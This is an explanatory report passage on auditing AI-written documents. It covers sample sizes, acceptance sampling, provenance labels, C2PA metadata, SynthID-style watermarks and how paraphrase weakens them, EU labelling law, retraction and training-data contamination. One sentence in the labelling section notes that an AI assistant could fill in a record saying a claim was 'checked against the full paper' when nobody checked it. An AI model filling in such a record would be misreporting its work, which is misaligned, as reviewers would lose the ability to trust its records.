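By the rule of three, finding no errors in 60 claims means that the error rate is probably below 5 per cent, and finding none in 300 means that it is probably below 1 per cent. In *Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer compared 30 randomly selected AI summaries of clinical trials with the trials' abstracts and found no hallucinations about the patients, the treatment, blinding or the use of a placebo. By the same rule, up to 10 per cent of summaries could still be wrong on any one of these items.

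If the auditor does find errors, the share of wrong claims in the sample, s, is the best estimate, and a Wilson interval gives the range around it. İlter used this formula, with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Six errors in 150 claims give an estimated error rate of 4 per cent, with an interval from 1.8 to 8.5 per cent. With 24 errors in 600 claims, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to between 2.7 and 5.9 per cent. Halving the width of the interval means checking roughly four times as many claims.

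These calculations assume that the auditor fixed the sample size beforehand. An auditor who keeps drawing claims and stops when the result looks good will report too low an error rate. *RiLACS* (2021) describes a solution for election audits called a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each ballot drawn, with a probability of, say, 95 per cent that all of them contain the true value. Officials can stop as soon as an interval rules out a wrong result. An auditor of documents could use the same method to stop early when a batch is clearly good or clearly bad.

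### Checkers who make mistakes

A checker who recognises only a fraction d of the errors will find one in a randomly chosen claim with probability dp, so the chance of finding none in n claims is (1 − dp)ⁿ. If d is 70 per cent, the required sample sizes increase as follows.

| Error rate | Claims needed, perfect checker | Claims needed, 70% of errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
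| 1% | 299 | 427 |

The highest plausible error rate when the checker finds no errors rises in the same way, to 3/(dn). An organisation can estimate d by planting known errors. But the correction works only if the checker had some chance of catching each error. If the 30 per cent that were missed are all of a kind the checker never notices, checking a larger sample will not reveal them either.

Checkers also mark true claims as wrong. If they do so for a fraction f of true claims, the rate they measure is

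measured rate = dp + f(1 − p).

If d is 70 per cent and f is only 2 per cent, a batch with a true error rate of 1 per cent appears to have a rate of 2.7 per cent. False alarms, on a much larger scale, also produced İlter's original figure of 17 per cent. He now recommends checking a sample of the apparent errors by hand before publishing a rate.

His data suggest also checking some of the references that appear to pass. His corrected software labelled 49 references as likely fabrications, but these included only five of the 13 actual fabrications. It had classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Denny and colleagues had a second reviewer examine every reference for which the first found no credible record. This protected authors from false accusations, but it could not catch a fabrication that the first reviewer had accepted.

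### Errors that cluster

The formulas also assume that errors are independent. If a careless author wrote one report and a careful author wrote the next, 50 claims from one report tell the auditor less about the whole store than 50 claims from 50 reports. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of claims sampled from each document and r is the correlation between errors in the same document. If r is 0, errors are scattered at random. If r is 1, a document's claims are either all right or all wrong, so checking a second claim adds nothing.

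If an auditor checks ten claims per document and r is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The required sample then rises from 59 claims to about 112, or to about 162 if the checker also misses 30 per cent of errors. At the same correlation, *LLMPEDIA*'s 20,092 claims, about ten per subject, would provide about as much information as 10,600 independent ones. Checking one claim per document avoids the design effect but requires opening many more documents.

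Errors in unchecked AI text may cluster strongly within documents. Wiki Education, a charity that trains people to edit Wikipedia, examined articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, more than two-thirds contained claims that were missing from the cited source. In most flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Because a detector chose the articles, these figures do not give Wikipedia's overall error rate. But they suggest that an auditor would learn more from checking two sentences in each of 50 articles than 50 sentences in each of two.

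### Accepting and rejecting batches

Manufacturers use samples to decide whether to accept a delivery, a practice called acceptance sampling. The buyer checks a fixed number of items and rejects the batch if the number of faulty ones exceeds a set limit, called the acceptance number. Otherwise, the buyer accepts it. The chance of accepting a bad batch is called the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one is called the producer's risk.

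Suppose an organisation considers a batch bad if 5 per cent of its claims are wrong and good if 1 per cent are wrong. Three possible plans for large batches with independent errors are as follows.

| Claims checked | Accept with at most | Chance of accepting a bad batch | Chance of rejecting a good batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 errors | 5% | 45% |
| 93 | 1 error | 5% | 24% |
| 181 | 4 errors | 5% | 4% |

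All three protect readers equally well, but the cheapest would reject nearly half of the good batches. Authors would soon stop taking the results seriously, and the organisation would waste money rechecking sound work.

Financial auditors face the same two risks, which the PCAOB calls incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. In its example of testing whether staff follow a procedure, an auditor will tolerate failures in at most 5 per cent of cases. A sample of 60 cases passes if it contains no failures and does not pass if it contains two or more. The example does not cover exactly one failure. If one failure were also allowed, a procedure with a true failure rate of 5 per cent would pass about 19 per cent of the time, so an organisation should decide beforehand whether to accept that risk. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection as less serious because it leads to extra work that usually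 brings the auditor to the right conclusion.

Deming's objection to accept-or-reject sampling applies when every batch comes from the same stable process. Such sampling is more useful when batches differ or quality may change. *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is meant for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. ISO says it also applies to records and administrative procedures. For AI-written documents, a new model or drafting tool is in effect a new process and needs its own series of results.

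The standard makes inspection stricter or more lenient according to recent results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the main rules:

- Inspection tightens if the buyer rejects two out of five or fewer consecutive batches.
- It returns to normal once five batches in a row pass.
- If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting deliveries on the basis of samples.
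- A good record earns reduced inspection, which ends as soon as one batch fails.

An organisation could apply the same rules to each team's reports. If a team's reports fail repeatedly, the organisation could stop filing its AI-written work until the team changes how it writes or checks reports. The checking method must stay the same, because a change in method may look like a change in the quality of the reports. In *Beyond fabrication*, twice as many of 30 AI-written papers passed when they were graded again with a different AI model and software.

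### Checking important claims more often

A simple random sample is as likely to include the year the first bed sensor went on sale as a sedative dose, although an error in the dose could do far more harm. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, and to sample from the rest. Combining the two groups still gives unbiased results if the auditor weights them correctly.

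Suppose the falls report contains 40 high-consequence claims, of which six are wrong, and 160 ordinary ones, of which four are wrong. An auditor checks all 40 high-consequence claims and a random 40 of the ordinary ones, finding all six errors in the first group and, on average, one in the second. Each ordinary claim in the sample represents four in the report, so the estimated total is 6 + (1 × 4) = 10 errors, or 5 per cent of all claims. Dividing the seven errors found by the 80 claims checked would give 8.8 per cent, which is too high because the sample overrepresents high-consequence claims, which have a higher error rate in this report.

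When some claims are more likely to be sampled than others, the auditor can estimate the total number of errors by counting each error found as one divided by its claim's probability of selection. Every claim must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for financial transactions that can use predictions, for example from an AI system, of which items are misstated. Good predictions reduce the number of items an auditor needs to check, and the method gives less and less weight to predictions that don't help. Very low selection probabilities are best avoided in small samples. If the auditor checks only one in 50 of the claims that an AI checker marks as safe, a single error among them adds 50 to the estimated total.

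### Random audits of AI-written text

One of the most careful audits so far comes from Kenya, where 16 clinics gave staff an AI tool that commented on their patient notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 1,500 consultations from July to September 2024, stratified in proportion to age group. Estimating a rate of 2 per cent to within one percentage point takes about 750 independent records, and they doubled that number to allow for a design effect of 2.

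Thirty doctors from outside the research team reviewed the cases, after a training workshop and a trial run on 30 records that four of the researchers had already scored. A second doctor rated a random 10 per cent of cases without seeing the first doctor's scores. The reviewers found hallucinations in 3.4 per cent of 1,469 responses and potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent. The clinicians' final notes at least partly reflected 67 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations, which an audit of the AI's output alone would not have shown.

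The same reviewers had safety concerns about 37 per cent of the notes clinicians wrote before consulting the AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for the AI's text, because the notes contained a whole plan of care and the AI only commented on it. Still, it shows why an audit of AI text needs a human baseline.

The study is less precise than its size suggests. Its published interval for the hallucination rate, 2.5 to 4.5 per cent, assumes that the records are independent. If errors clustered as much as the researchers had planned for, the interval should be about 1.4 times as wide. One reviewer also contributed 10 of the 37 cases of major concern, although no reviewer was assigned more than 120 records, about 8 per cent of the total. The trial run, which all 30 reviewers had passed, evidently did not make their standards uniform.

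Taylor and colleagues' audit at the University of California, Davis, was quicker but provided weaker evidence. They asked 31 doctors who had volunteered to try an AI scribe to assess 20 of their own draft notes each, and received 356 of the 620 assessments. The doctors reported omissions in 18 per cent of the notes they assessed, hallucinations in 11.5 per cent and errors with a severity of 4 or 5 in 5.3 per cent. Filling in the assessment form took a median of 38 seconds.

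The doctors did not select their notes at random, and those who skipped assessments may have had different results. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited randomly selected notes, which deals with the selection problem, but they too judged their own notes. One advantage of self-auditing is that the doctor can remember the consultation, while an outside reviewer would need a recording.

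Zorcic and colleagues had earlier checked 96 randomly selected trial summaries. The AI reported the sample size correctly in 85.4 per cent of them and the patient population in 97.9 per cent. One person checked the summaries against abstracts, not full papers. The low hallucination rates in the later check of 30 summaries do not count cases where a summary left out something in the abstract.

The audits used different tools, units and definitions, so their error rates cannot be ranked. They also cover only medicine. A consultancy or ministry could copy Agweyu and colleagues' design, but its own reports may have different error rates.

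### What a sample misses

Sampling measures the errors in a collection of documents but does little to remove them. Many affected papers have only one or two fabricated references, which a small sample can easily miss. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, an auditor who checks five has a 12.5 per cent chance of finding it, and would have to check 38 to have a 95 per cent chance. A collection of 20,000 claims that passes an audit with a 5 per cent error threshold may still contain close to 1,000 false ones.

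Omissions are even harder to catch, because a sample of a report's claims cannot include what the report leaves out. The falls report, for example, omits the trial's finding that sensors did not reduce fractures. The PCAOB describes an equivalent problem in accounting. Sampling recorded sales will not reveal unrecorded ones, so the auditor samples shipping documents and looks for the matching sales. An auditor of reports can likewise draw findings at random from the sources and check whether the report mentions the important ones.

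### Deterrence and gaming

A small chance of detection adds up for an author who is repeatedly careless. If an auditor checks five references in each paper, an author who files 20 papers, each with one fabricated reference among 40, has a 93 per cent chance of being caught at least once. This should deter authors if they know about the audits and getting caught has consequences.

Some evidence from Wikipedia suggests that checks change behaviour, although the checks there were not random. Wiki Education runs its participants' edits through an AI detector, Pangram, and asks participants whose text is flagged to confirm each claim by quoting the passage they relied on. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of student contributions flagged as AI-generated peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10 per cent after the checks began that autumn. Training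 and new guidance started at about the same time and may explain part of the fall. Some students may also have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way of measuring how much Pangram misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged text for unsupported claims would at least show how many of those errors the detector misses.

Wikipedia editors have also used escalating penalties. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays translators who use AI to translate articles. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes how the editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. Editors then ruled that a translator with four warnings in six months would be blocked after one more failure, and that other editors could presume the translator's work unreliable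 and delete it. OKA's president said some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent, so an auditor could sample authors with such output more heavily.

Checking the first few articles on a list was reasonable as a quick test, but it would be a poor routine, because translators who knew about it could polish those articles and neglect the rest. The organisation should tell authors that it audits, but draw the sample only after they have submitted the final version. Random selection also matters when a good record earns a team fewer audits, because a team that knows which months the auditor will skip can be less careful in those months.

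Authors can also make a report look better without correcting anything. Adding 200 trivial but true claims to the falls report would halve its error rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent, but the report would still contain the same ten errors. Auditors can expose this by reporting the number of serious errors per document as well as the rate. Authors can replace precise claims with ones too vague to check, so a rising share of uncheckable claims is a warning sign. If evidence that the author should have kept is missing, the auditor can record the missing evidence itself as a failure. The PCAOB ordinarily does this when testing whether staff followed a procedure.

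An author can also exploit the sampling by resubmitting a rejected batch. Under the 59-claim plan, a batch with 5 per cent of its claims wrong has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the author may resubmit it unchanged and get a new random sample each time, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 39 per cent. The organisation should therefore require a full check of any rejected batch before accepting a new version.

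Authors will also concentrate on whatever the audit measures, so an audit that only looks up references would have the same weakness as arXiv's ban. Auditors should therefore read some of the sampled claims in full against their sources, and authors should not know in advance which ones.

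## Labelling the origin of claims and recalling those found false

An audit may reveal that the bed-sensor figure in the invented falls report is wrong, but not who has used it since. The care authority can find that out quickly only if those who used it recorded where they got it. Such a record, called provenance, covers where a claim or document came from, who or what produced it, and who checked it. Groth and Moreau (2013) note in *PROV-Overview* that people can use provenance to judge how far to trust something.

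### What a useful label records

A useful label records what produced the text, which source supports it, who checked it, when, against what, and with what result. An organisation can label a document as a whole or label each claim separately, and the falls report shows that the difference is large.

| | Label on the whole report | Label on the sensor claim at filing | The claim's label after a check |
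|---|---|---|---|
| What produced the text | An AI assistant and the analyst | An AI assistant, with its version; no human edits | No change |
| Supporting source | A reference list | The bed-sensor trial; no passage given | The trial's results section, which gives 12 per cent |
| Who checked it | The manager | Nobody | A named colleague |
| Against what | Not recorded | Nothing | The full trial paper |
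| When | 9 March | Never | 20 April |
| Result | Approved | Not checked | False: 30 should be 12 |

The label on the whole report is accurate, but it gives the budget paper's author no reason to doubt the 30 per cent figure. The label on the claim shows that nobody had opened the published trial. If the authority had also required a supporting passage, the analyst would have searched the trial for a sentence containing the figure and found none.

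The analyst should not let the AI assistant fill in the rows about checking, because a language model can generate "checked against the full paper" as easily as it generated the 30 per cent figure, even if no one has checked the paper.

Recording the model's version helps trace faulty claims, as a batch number helps trace faulty products. If a new version is found to misquote its sources, as some were in Onweller and colleagues' tests, the authority can list every claim that version produced and check those first.

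Labelling all 200 claims by hand would cost $200 if each took a minute and the person doing it earned $60 an hour. It would be cheaper for software to mark every claim "not checked" by default, and for authors to complete the labels only for claims that a decision depends on or that others are likely to reuse.

### AI-written does not mean false

The label needs separate entries for who wrote a claim and who checked it, because neither can be inferred from the other. Most claims in the AI-written falls report are right, while Baethge and Jergas found serious quotation errors in medical papers, almost all of them written by people. A reader who treats "made by AI" as a warning and "made by a human" as a guarantee will doubt correct claims and accept false ones.

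Labels can still change how readers behave. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. But lower engagement doesn't necessarily mean lower belief. A general drop in trust would not help much either, because readers who trust all 200 claims slightly less are no better at picking out the ten wrong ones. It would also give authors a reason to hide their use of AI.

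An organisation can test labels before adopting them by giving staff a mixture of true and false claims, each with a randomly chosen label, and counting how many of each kind they accept. Suppose an "AI-generated" label cuts acceptance of false claims from 80 to 60 per cent, and of true claims from 90 to 70. The label has made staff more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A label reading "not checked against the source" should work better if it prompts readers to open the source, because they would then reject mainly the false claims.

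### A vocabulary for recording origins

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the vocabulary's three main concepts. Entities are things such as documents, datasets and charts. Activities use existing entities and produce new ones. Agents are the people, organisations or software with some responsibility for an activity.

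In one example, a blogger called Betty thinks a crime chart in an online newspaper contains an error. The chart's provenance record shows that Derek, who works for a company called Chart Generators Inc, combined a government dataset with a list of regions and then drew the chart from the result. Betty now knows which steps could have introduced the error and whom to ask.

The same relations describe the sensor claim.

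| PROV relation | In the falls example |
|---|---|
| Usage | The drafting session used the trial's abstract |
| Generation | The session produced the sensor sentence |
| Association | The AI assistant and the analyst took part in the session |
| Delegation | The analyst acted on behalf of the care authority |
| Derivation | The budget paper's author took the figure from the sensor sentence |

These links point backwards in time, so following them traces a claim to its origin. For a recall, the authority follows them forwards, from the sensor sentence to everything derived from it. PROV also treats each version of a document as a separate entity, so after the authority corrects the falls report, the record will still show that the budget paper relied on the old version.

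PROV is only a format, so a person or program has to write the record and may get it wrong. Even a correct record can mislead, because it would show that the drafting session used the trial's abstract but not that the resulting sentence misreports the trial. PROV also leaves users to define agents' roles, so the authority would have to add "checker" itself.

### Signed metadata

A provenance record is more useful if readers can tell that it belongs to the file in front of them and that nobody has altered the record. A technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is meant to let them check both. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how software gathers statements about a file, signs them digitally, and binds the statements and signature together in a package called a manifest.

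The signature protects the label but does not guarantee that the content is true. The authority could sign the falls report with the 30 per cent figure in it, and the signature would still pass every check.

Plain text is hard to label because it has no separate place for metadata. C2PA's solution uses 256 invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Each stands for one possible value of a byte, so software can write the whole manifest into the text without changing its appearance. They can also survive copying and pasting.

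In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this breaks the rules for using those characters. They concede that the design is unlikely to interfere with searching, as invisible characters often do. For a recall, the larger problem is that the label is easily lost. Copying only the sensor sentence may leave the manifest behind, and retyping it certainly will. Software that cleans up text may also delete the characters.

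C2PA also lets organisations keep manifests in a separate repository. This avoids putting invisible characters in the text, but a sentence pasted into an email then carries no label.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A statistical watermark is harder to lose because it is in the words themselves. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's version, which Google uses in its Gemini models. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of the same method.

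A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and drawing one at random. SynthID-Text changes how the model draws that token.

1. The software draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, so likely tokens may appear more than once.
2. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
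3. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher score wins. Ties are settled at random.
4. The winners compete again with fresh scores until one candidate is left, and the model outputs it.

To detect the watermark, someone with the key recalculates the scores of the tokens in the text and averages them. Ordinary text should average about 0.5. In watermarked text, a winner chosen from two different candidates scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. If both candidates are the same token, the choice has no effect and the average stays at 0.5.

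A simplified watermark with one round shows why length matters. If the two candidates differ half the time, watermarked text has an average score of 0.625. Over 200 tokens, ordinary text averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the watermark stands out by 3.5 standard deviations. Over a 20-token sentence, it stands out by only about one, which could easily be chance. The signal is about as weak when the 200 tokens are mixed with 2,000 tokens of human writing. Further rounds strengthen the signal, but each adds less than the last.

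In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens each.

| Change to the watermarked text | Watermarked texts detected | Other texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0–0.5% |
| Synonyms for 30% of words | 98% | 0.5% |
| Synonyms for 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% |
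| Paraphrase with some reordering | 89.5% | 23% |
| Placed in 5 times as much human text | 98.5% | 27% |
| Placed in 10 times as much human text | 99.5% | 53% |

The high detection rates in the last two rows are misleading. Han and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best overall score in each test, so the detector's failure appears as false alarms. With ten times as much human text, the detector would rank a watermarked text above an unwatermarked one only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

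They used a small model and were proposing a rival method, so these figures may not match a commercial system's. But paraphrase is a known weakness. Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) write in *SAMARK* that even watermarks based on the meaning of sentences still have difficulty withstanding the rewording of whole paragraphs, because it changes the order of the sentences.

Watermarks also work poorly on figures and names. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", after which only "Mathematica" can come next, so the watermark has no choice of words to influence. The sensor claim is a single short factual sentence, which is about the worst case for a watermark.

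Even a clear positive result shows only that a particular company's model was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Each company has its own key, so a negative result does not mean that a person wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their press releases could leave an AI signature in them. That is right about translations, where Claude chooses every word, but Anthropic explains that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected.

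### Detectors that work after the fact

AI detectors look for statistical or stylistic differences between human and machine writing. They need no key, so an organisation can run them on old documents and on text from any model. Dathathri and colleagues describe the detectors' performance as inconsistent. Detectors do badly on text unlike their training data, may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often, and need retraining as models' writing becomes more like people's.

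Suppose that 200 of the authority's 1,000 documents are AI-written, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 180 AI-written documents and 40 human-written ones, so 18 per cent of the documents it flags are human-written. That may be accurate enough to choose which documents to audit, but it is a poor basis for disciplining anyone. The detector also doesn't identify which claims are wrong.

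### What survives reuse

Most labels disappear when someone reuses the text. The table below shows what would happen to each kind of label on the sensor sentence.

| Label | Author copies the sentence | Author paraphrases it | Another AI model summarises the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on the report's cover | Gone | Gone | Gone, unless the summary repeats it |
| Signed metadata in the file | Gone | Gone | Gone, unless the software passes it on |
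| Invisible characters in the text | Present only if the author copied them too | Gone | Probably gone |
| Watermark | Present, but too short to detect | Weaker still | Gone; the second model may add its own |
| Link in a provenance database | Present if somebody records the reuse | Present if somebody records the reuse | Present if the software records its sources |

Only the method in the last row is independent of the wording, so it works equally well for a summary or a translation, but somebody has to record the new use. For an internal document store, a database of links is therefore a better choice than a watermark.

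### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text so that software can detect it. Professional users of those systems must also visibly disclose the origin of AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on the article that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, so both duties are now in force. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms. The marking rule covers AI-written summaries but not spelling corrections or translations.

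A voluntary code of practice, which had around 190 signatories in July 2026, gives the technical details. According to the law firm Freshfields, it requires watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says signatories must also keep existing metadata marks when their systems transform content, where technically feasible.

Users do not have to disclose AI text if a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standard, reviewers must know the subject and examine the substance, and must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count, and the exemption lapses if somebody uses AI to make substantive changes after sign-off.

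The disclosure duty does not cover the falls report as long as it stays inside the authority, because internal documents are not "published". Nor does it cover a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations. If the authority put the report on its website, the report would need a label unless somebody had properly reviewed it, and the manager's review was probably not thorough enough.

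The exemption rewards checking, but it also makes it hard to tell why a text has no label. A person may have written it, an AI system may have written it and an expert checked it, or the publisher may have ignored the law. Creatives Unite reported that the first draft of the code would have required publishers who claimed the exemption to document who was responsible, how they reviewed the text, when they approved it and which version was final. An organisation that also kept this record for internal reports, and added the evidence the reviewer used, would have a good label for whole documents but would still need labels on its most important claims.

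### How well retraction works

A scientific journal can recall a false or unreliable paper by publishing a retraction, a notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers in the biomedical database PubMed. In open-access articles, they found 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited one of these papers after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of the passages, or 5.4 per cent, acknowledged the retraction.

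They left out citations from the year of the retraction, so most citing authors should have had time to see the notice. Retraction also did not change how authors cited the papers.

Citations of notorious papers acknowledge retractions more often. One of the earlier cases that Hsiao and Schneider list is Andrew Wakefield's study linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. From 2005 to 2010, 38 per cent of citations acknowledged the retraction, and from 2011 to 2018, 72 per cent did. Publicity probably explains much of the difference from ordinary papers. A wrong figure in a planning paper won't get that publicity, so its users need to be told about it directly.

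Whether retraction reduces citations is less clear. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a systematic review, found that 621 of 792 papers (78 per cent) received citations after retraction, and that 238 of the 792 (30 per cent) received more after it than before. But a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand. An earlier study that compared equal periods before and after retraction found that citations fell for 240 of 250 papers. Retraction therefore seems to slow the spread of a paper without stopping it.

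Some readers never see a retraction notice because the copy they find does not carry one. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* examined 120 retracted papers and found that only 98, or 82 per cent, had a clear label on at least one public version. The Committee on Publication Ethics says in its guidelines that retracted papers should remain accessible and be labelled. In 2024 the American standards organisation NISO issued guidance on how publishers and databases should communicate retractions.

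False claims can also keep spreading after the citation to their source is dropped. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study of one retracted paper whose methods or results were described in 35 later papers. Those 35 papers were cited another 161 times, and 23 of those citations relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. Notifying only the people who had cited the retracted paper would have missed these cases.

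Most fabricated references have not reached this stage. Publishers had acted on fewer than 60 of the affected papers in Topaz's audit. The number is low partly because some of the papers were only weeks old and many publishers may not have known about the problem. But it still shows that false references stay in place until somebody reports them. According to Retraction Watch, Topaz's team wants indexing services to attach warnings that travel with a reference, and publishers to screen papers they have already published.

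The care authority can correct its own budget paper, training manual and templates, and can require staff to respond, whereas a journal cannot edit the papers that cite a retracted one.

### A recall procedure

1. **Confirm the error.** Compare the claim with the evidence and write down both versions, with the source of the correct one.
2. **Put a temporary warning on the original.** Do this before starting the search, and stop the AI assistant from retrieving the passage, so that nobody makes new copies in the meantime.
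3. **Find the dependants.** Follow the recorded links forward from the claim, then search for its wording and figures to find copies that nobody linked. Repeat both searches for each copy.
4. **Notify the owners.** Tell each one what was wrong, what the correct claim is, where it appears in their document and when they need to reply. Start with documents that led to decisions.
5. **Correct the documents and reconsider what depends on them.** Changing 30 to 12 in the budget paper is not enough if the case for buying sensors fails at 12.
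6. **Mark the original permanently.** Keep it readable, with the correction beside the false sentence. If the authority deleted the report, readers of later documents could not find out where the figure came from.
7. **Search again after a few months.** New copies suggest that somebody is still using an uncorrected source.

Two independent searches can also give an estimate of how many copies remain undiscovered. Suppose the recorded links lead to 20 copies, a text search finds 15, and ten copies appear in both. The text search has found half of the 20 linked copies. If it also found half of all copies, the total is about

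20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

The two searches together found 25 different copies, so about five have not been found. That estimate is probably too low, because a copy that somebody paraphrased without recording its source is hard to find by either method. But it is more informative than a report that staff corrected all the copies they knew about.

### Why labels have to come first

A recall that follows recorded sources stops at the first author who did not record one. If each author records the source of a claim with probability q, the recall reaches a copy k steps from the original with probability qᵏ.

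| Authors who record their source | One step away | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

The training manual is two steps from the falls report. If half of the authority's authors record their sources, there is only a one in four chance that both steps were recorded and the manual can be traced from the report. A text search may still find the manual, but it will be least reliable for paraphrases and summaries.

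If an analyst doesn't record the source of a claim when writing it, nobody can fully repair the omission later. At the time of writing, the source should be open on the screen, and recording it takes seconds. Two years later, the analyst may have left and the AI tool may have deleted the session.

Software can do much of the recording. Dathathri and colleagues mention that a company could identify AI text by storing everything its model generates and searching for matches, but this would require much coordination and raise privacy concerns. Both problems are smaller for an organisation that logs only its own assistant, though patient data would still need protection. The log could record which passages the assistant retrieved for each answer. If it were connected to the document store, it could also record which documents later used that answer. The European code of practice treats internal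 logging as optional, so an organisation should not assume that its supplier keeps a log.

Documents already in the store have no such records, so the accurate label for them is "origin unknown, not checked". Whoever next relies on one of their claims can look for the evidence and complete that claim's label.

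## Keeping document errors out of future training data

A recall can correct documents, but not a language model already trained on them. Developers train models largely on text from the web, where many organisations publish their reports. Some organisations also train models on their internal files.

Training on bad documents can damage a model in two ways that people often confuse. The model may learn a specific false claim, such as the invented falls report's statement that bed sensors cut night-time falls by 30 per cent. A model trained on other models' output may also lose variety and stop producing less common true statements, such as the trial's finding that sensors did not reduce fractures. Researchers call severe loss of variety model collapse. Deleting the 30 per cent figure from the training text would not restore the fracture finding, and a varied training set can still contain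 the wrong figure.

### From a bad scan to GPT-3

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in at least 22 scientific papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s. The articles were printed in two columns, and the software that digitised them read straight across the gap, joining "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". Two Iranian papers then used the phrase in 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a common laboratory technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

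In 2022, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a Springer Nature paper. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Springer Nature retracted that paper, but Elsevier defended the phrase in one of its own papers as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The structures in the Elsevier paper were cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

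To test whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues asked them to continue passages from the 1950s articles. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-3's training data included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely entered the training data that way.

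This is good evidence that the models had trained on the faulty scan or on copies of it. The evidence that they got the phrase from Common Crawl is weaker, because GPT-3 was also much larger than GPT-2 and might have retained a phrase that a smaller model would have missed. It is even less clear whether models then put the phrase into new papers. The first two Iranian papers came before GPT-3, and later authors could have made the same translation mistake or copied each other. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* overstates the evidence by suggesting that the tests proved AI had spread the phrase to authors.

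The phrase was also unusually easy to trace because hardly anybody would write it by chance. A wrong but plausible figure, such as 30 per cent, would be much harder to trace. Freethink points out that the method can find only errors somebody already knows about.

### Why repetition matters

Each passage a model is trained on very slightly changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments in which knowledge of a fact built up through many such small changes and faded if the fact did not come up again.

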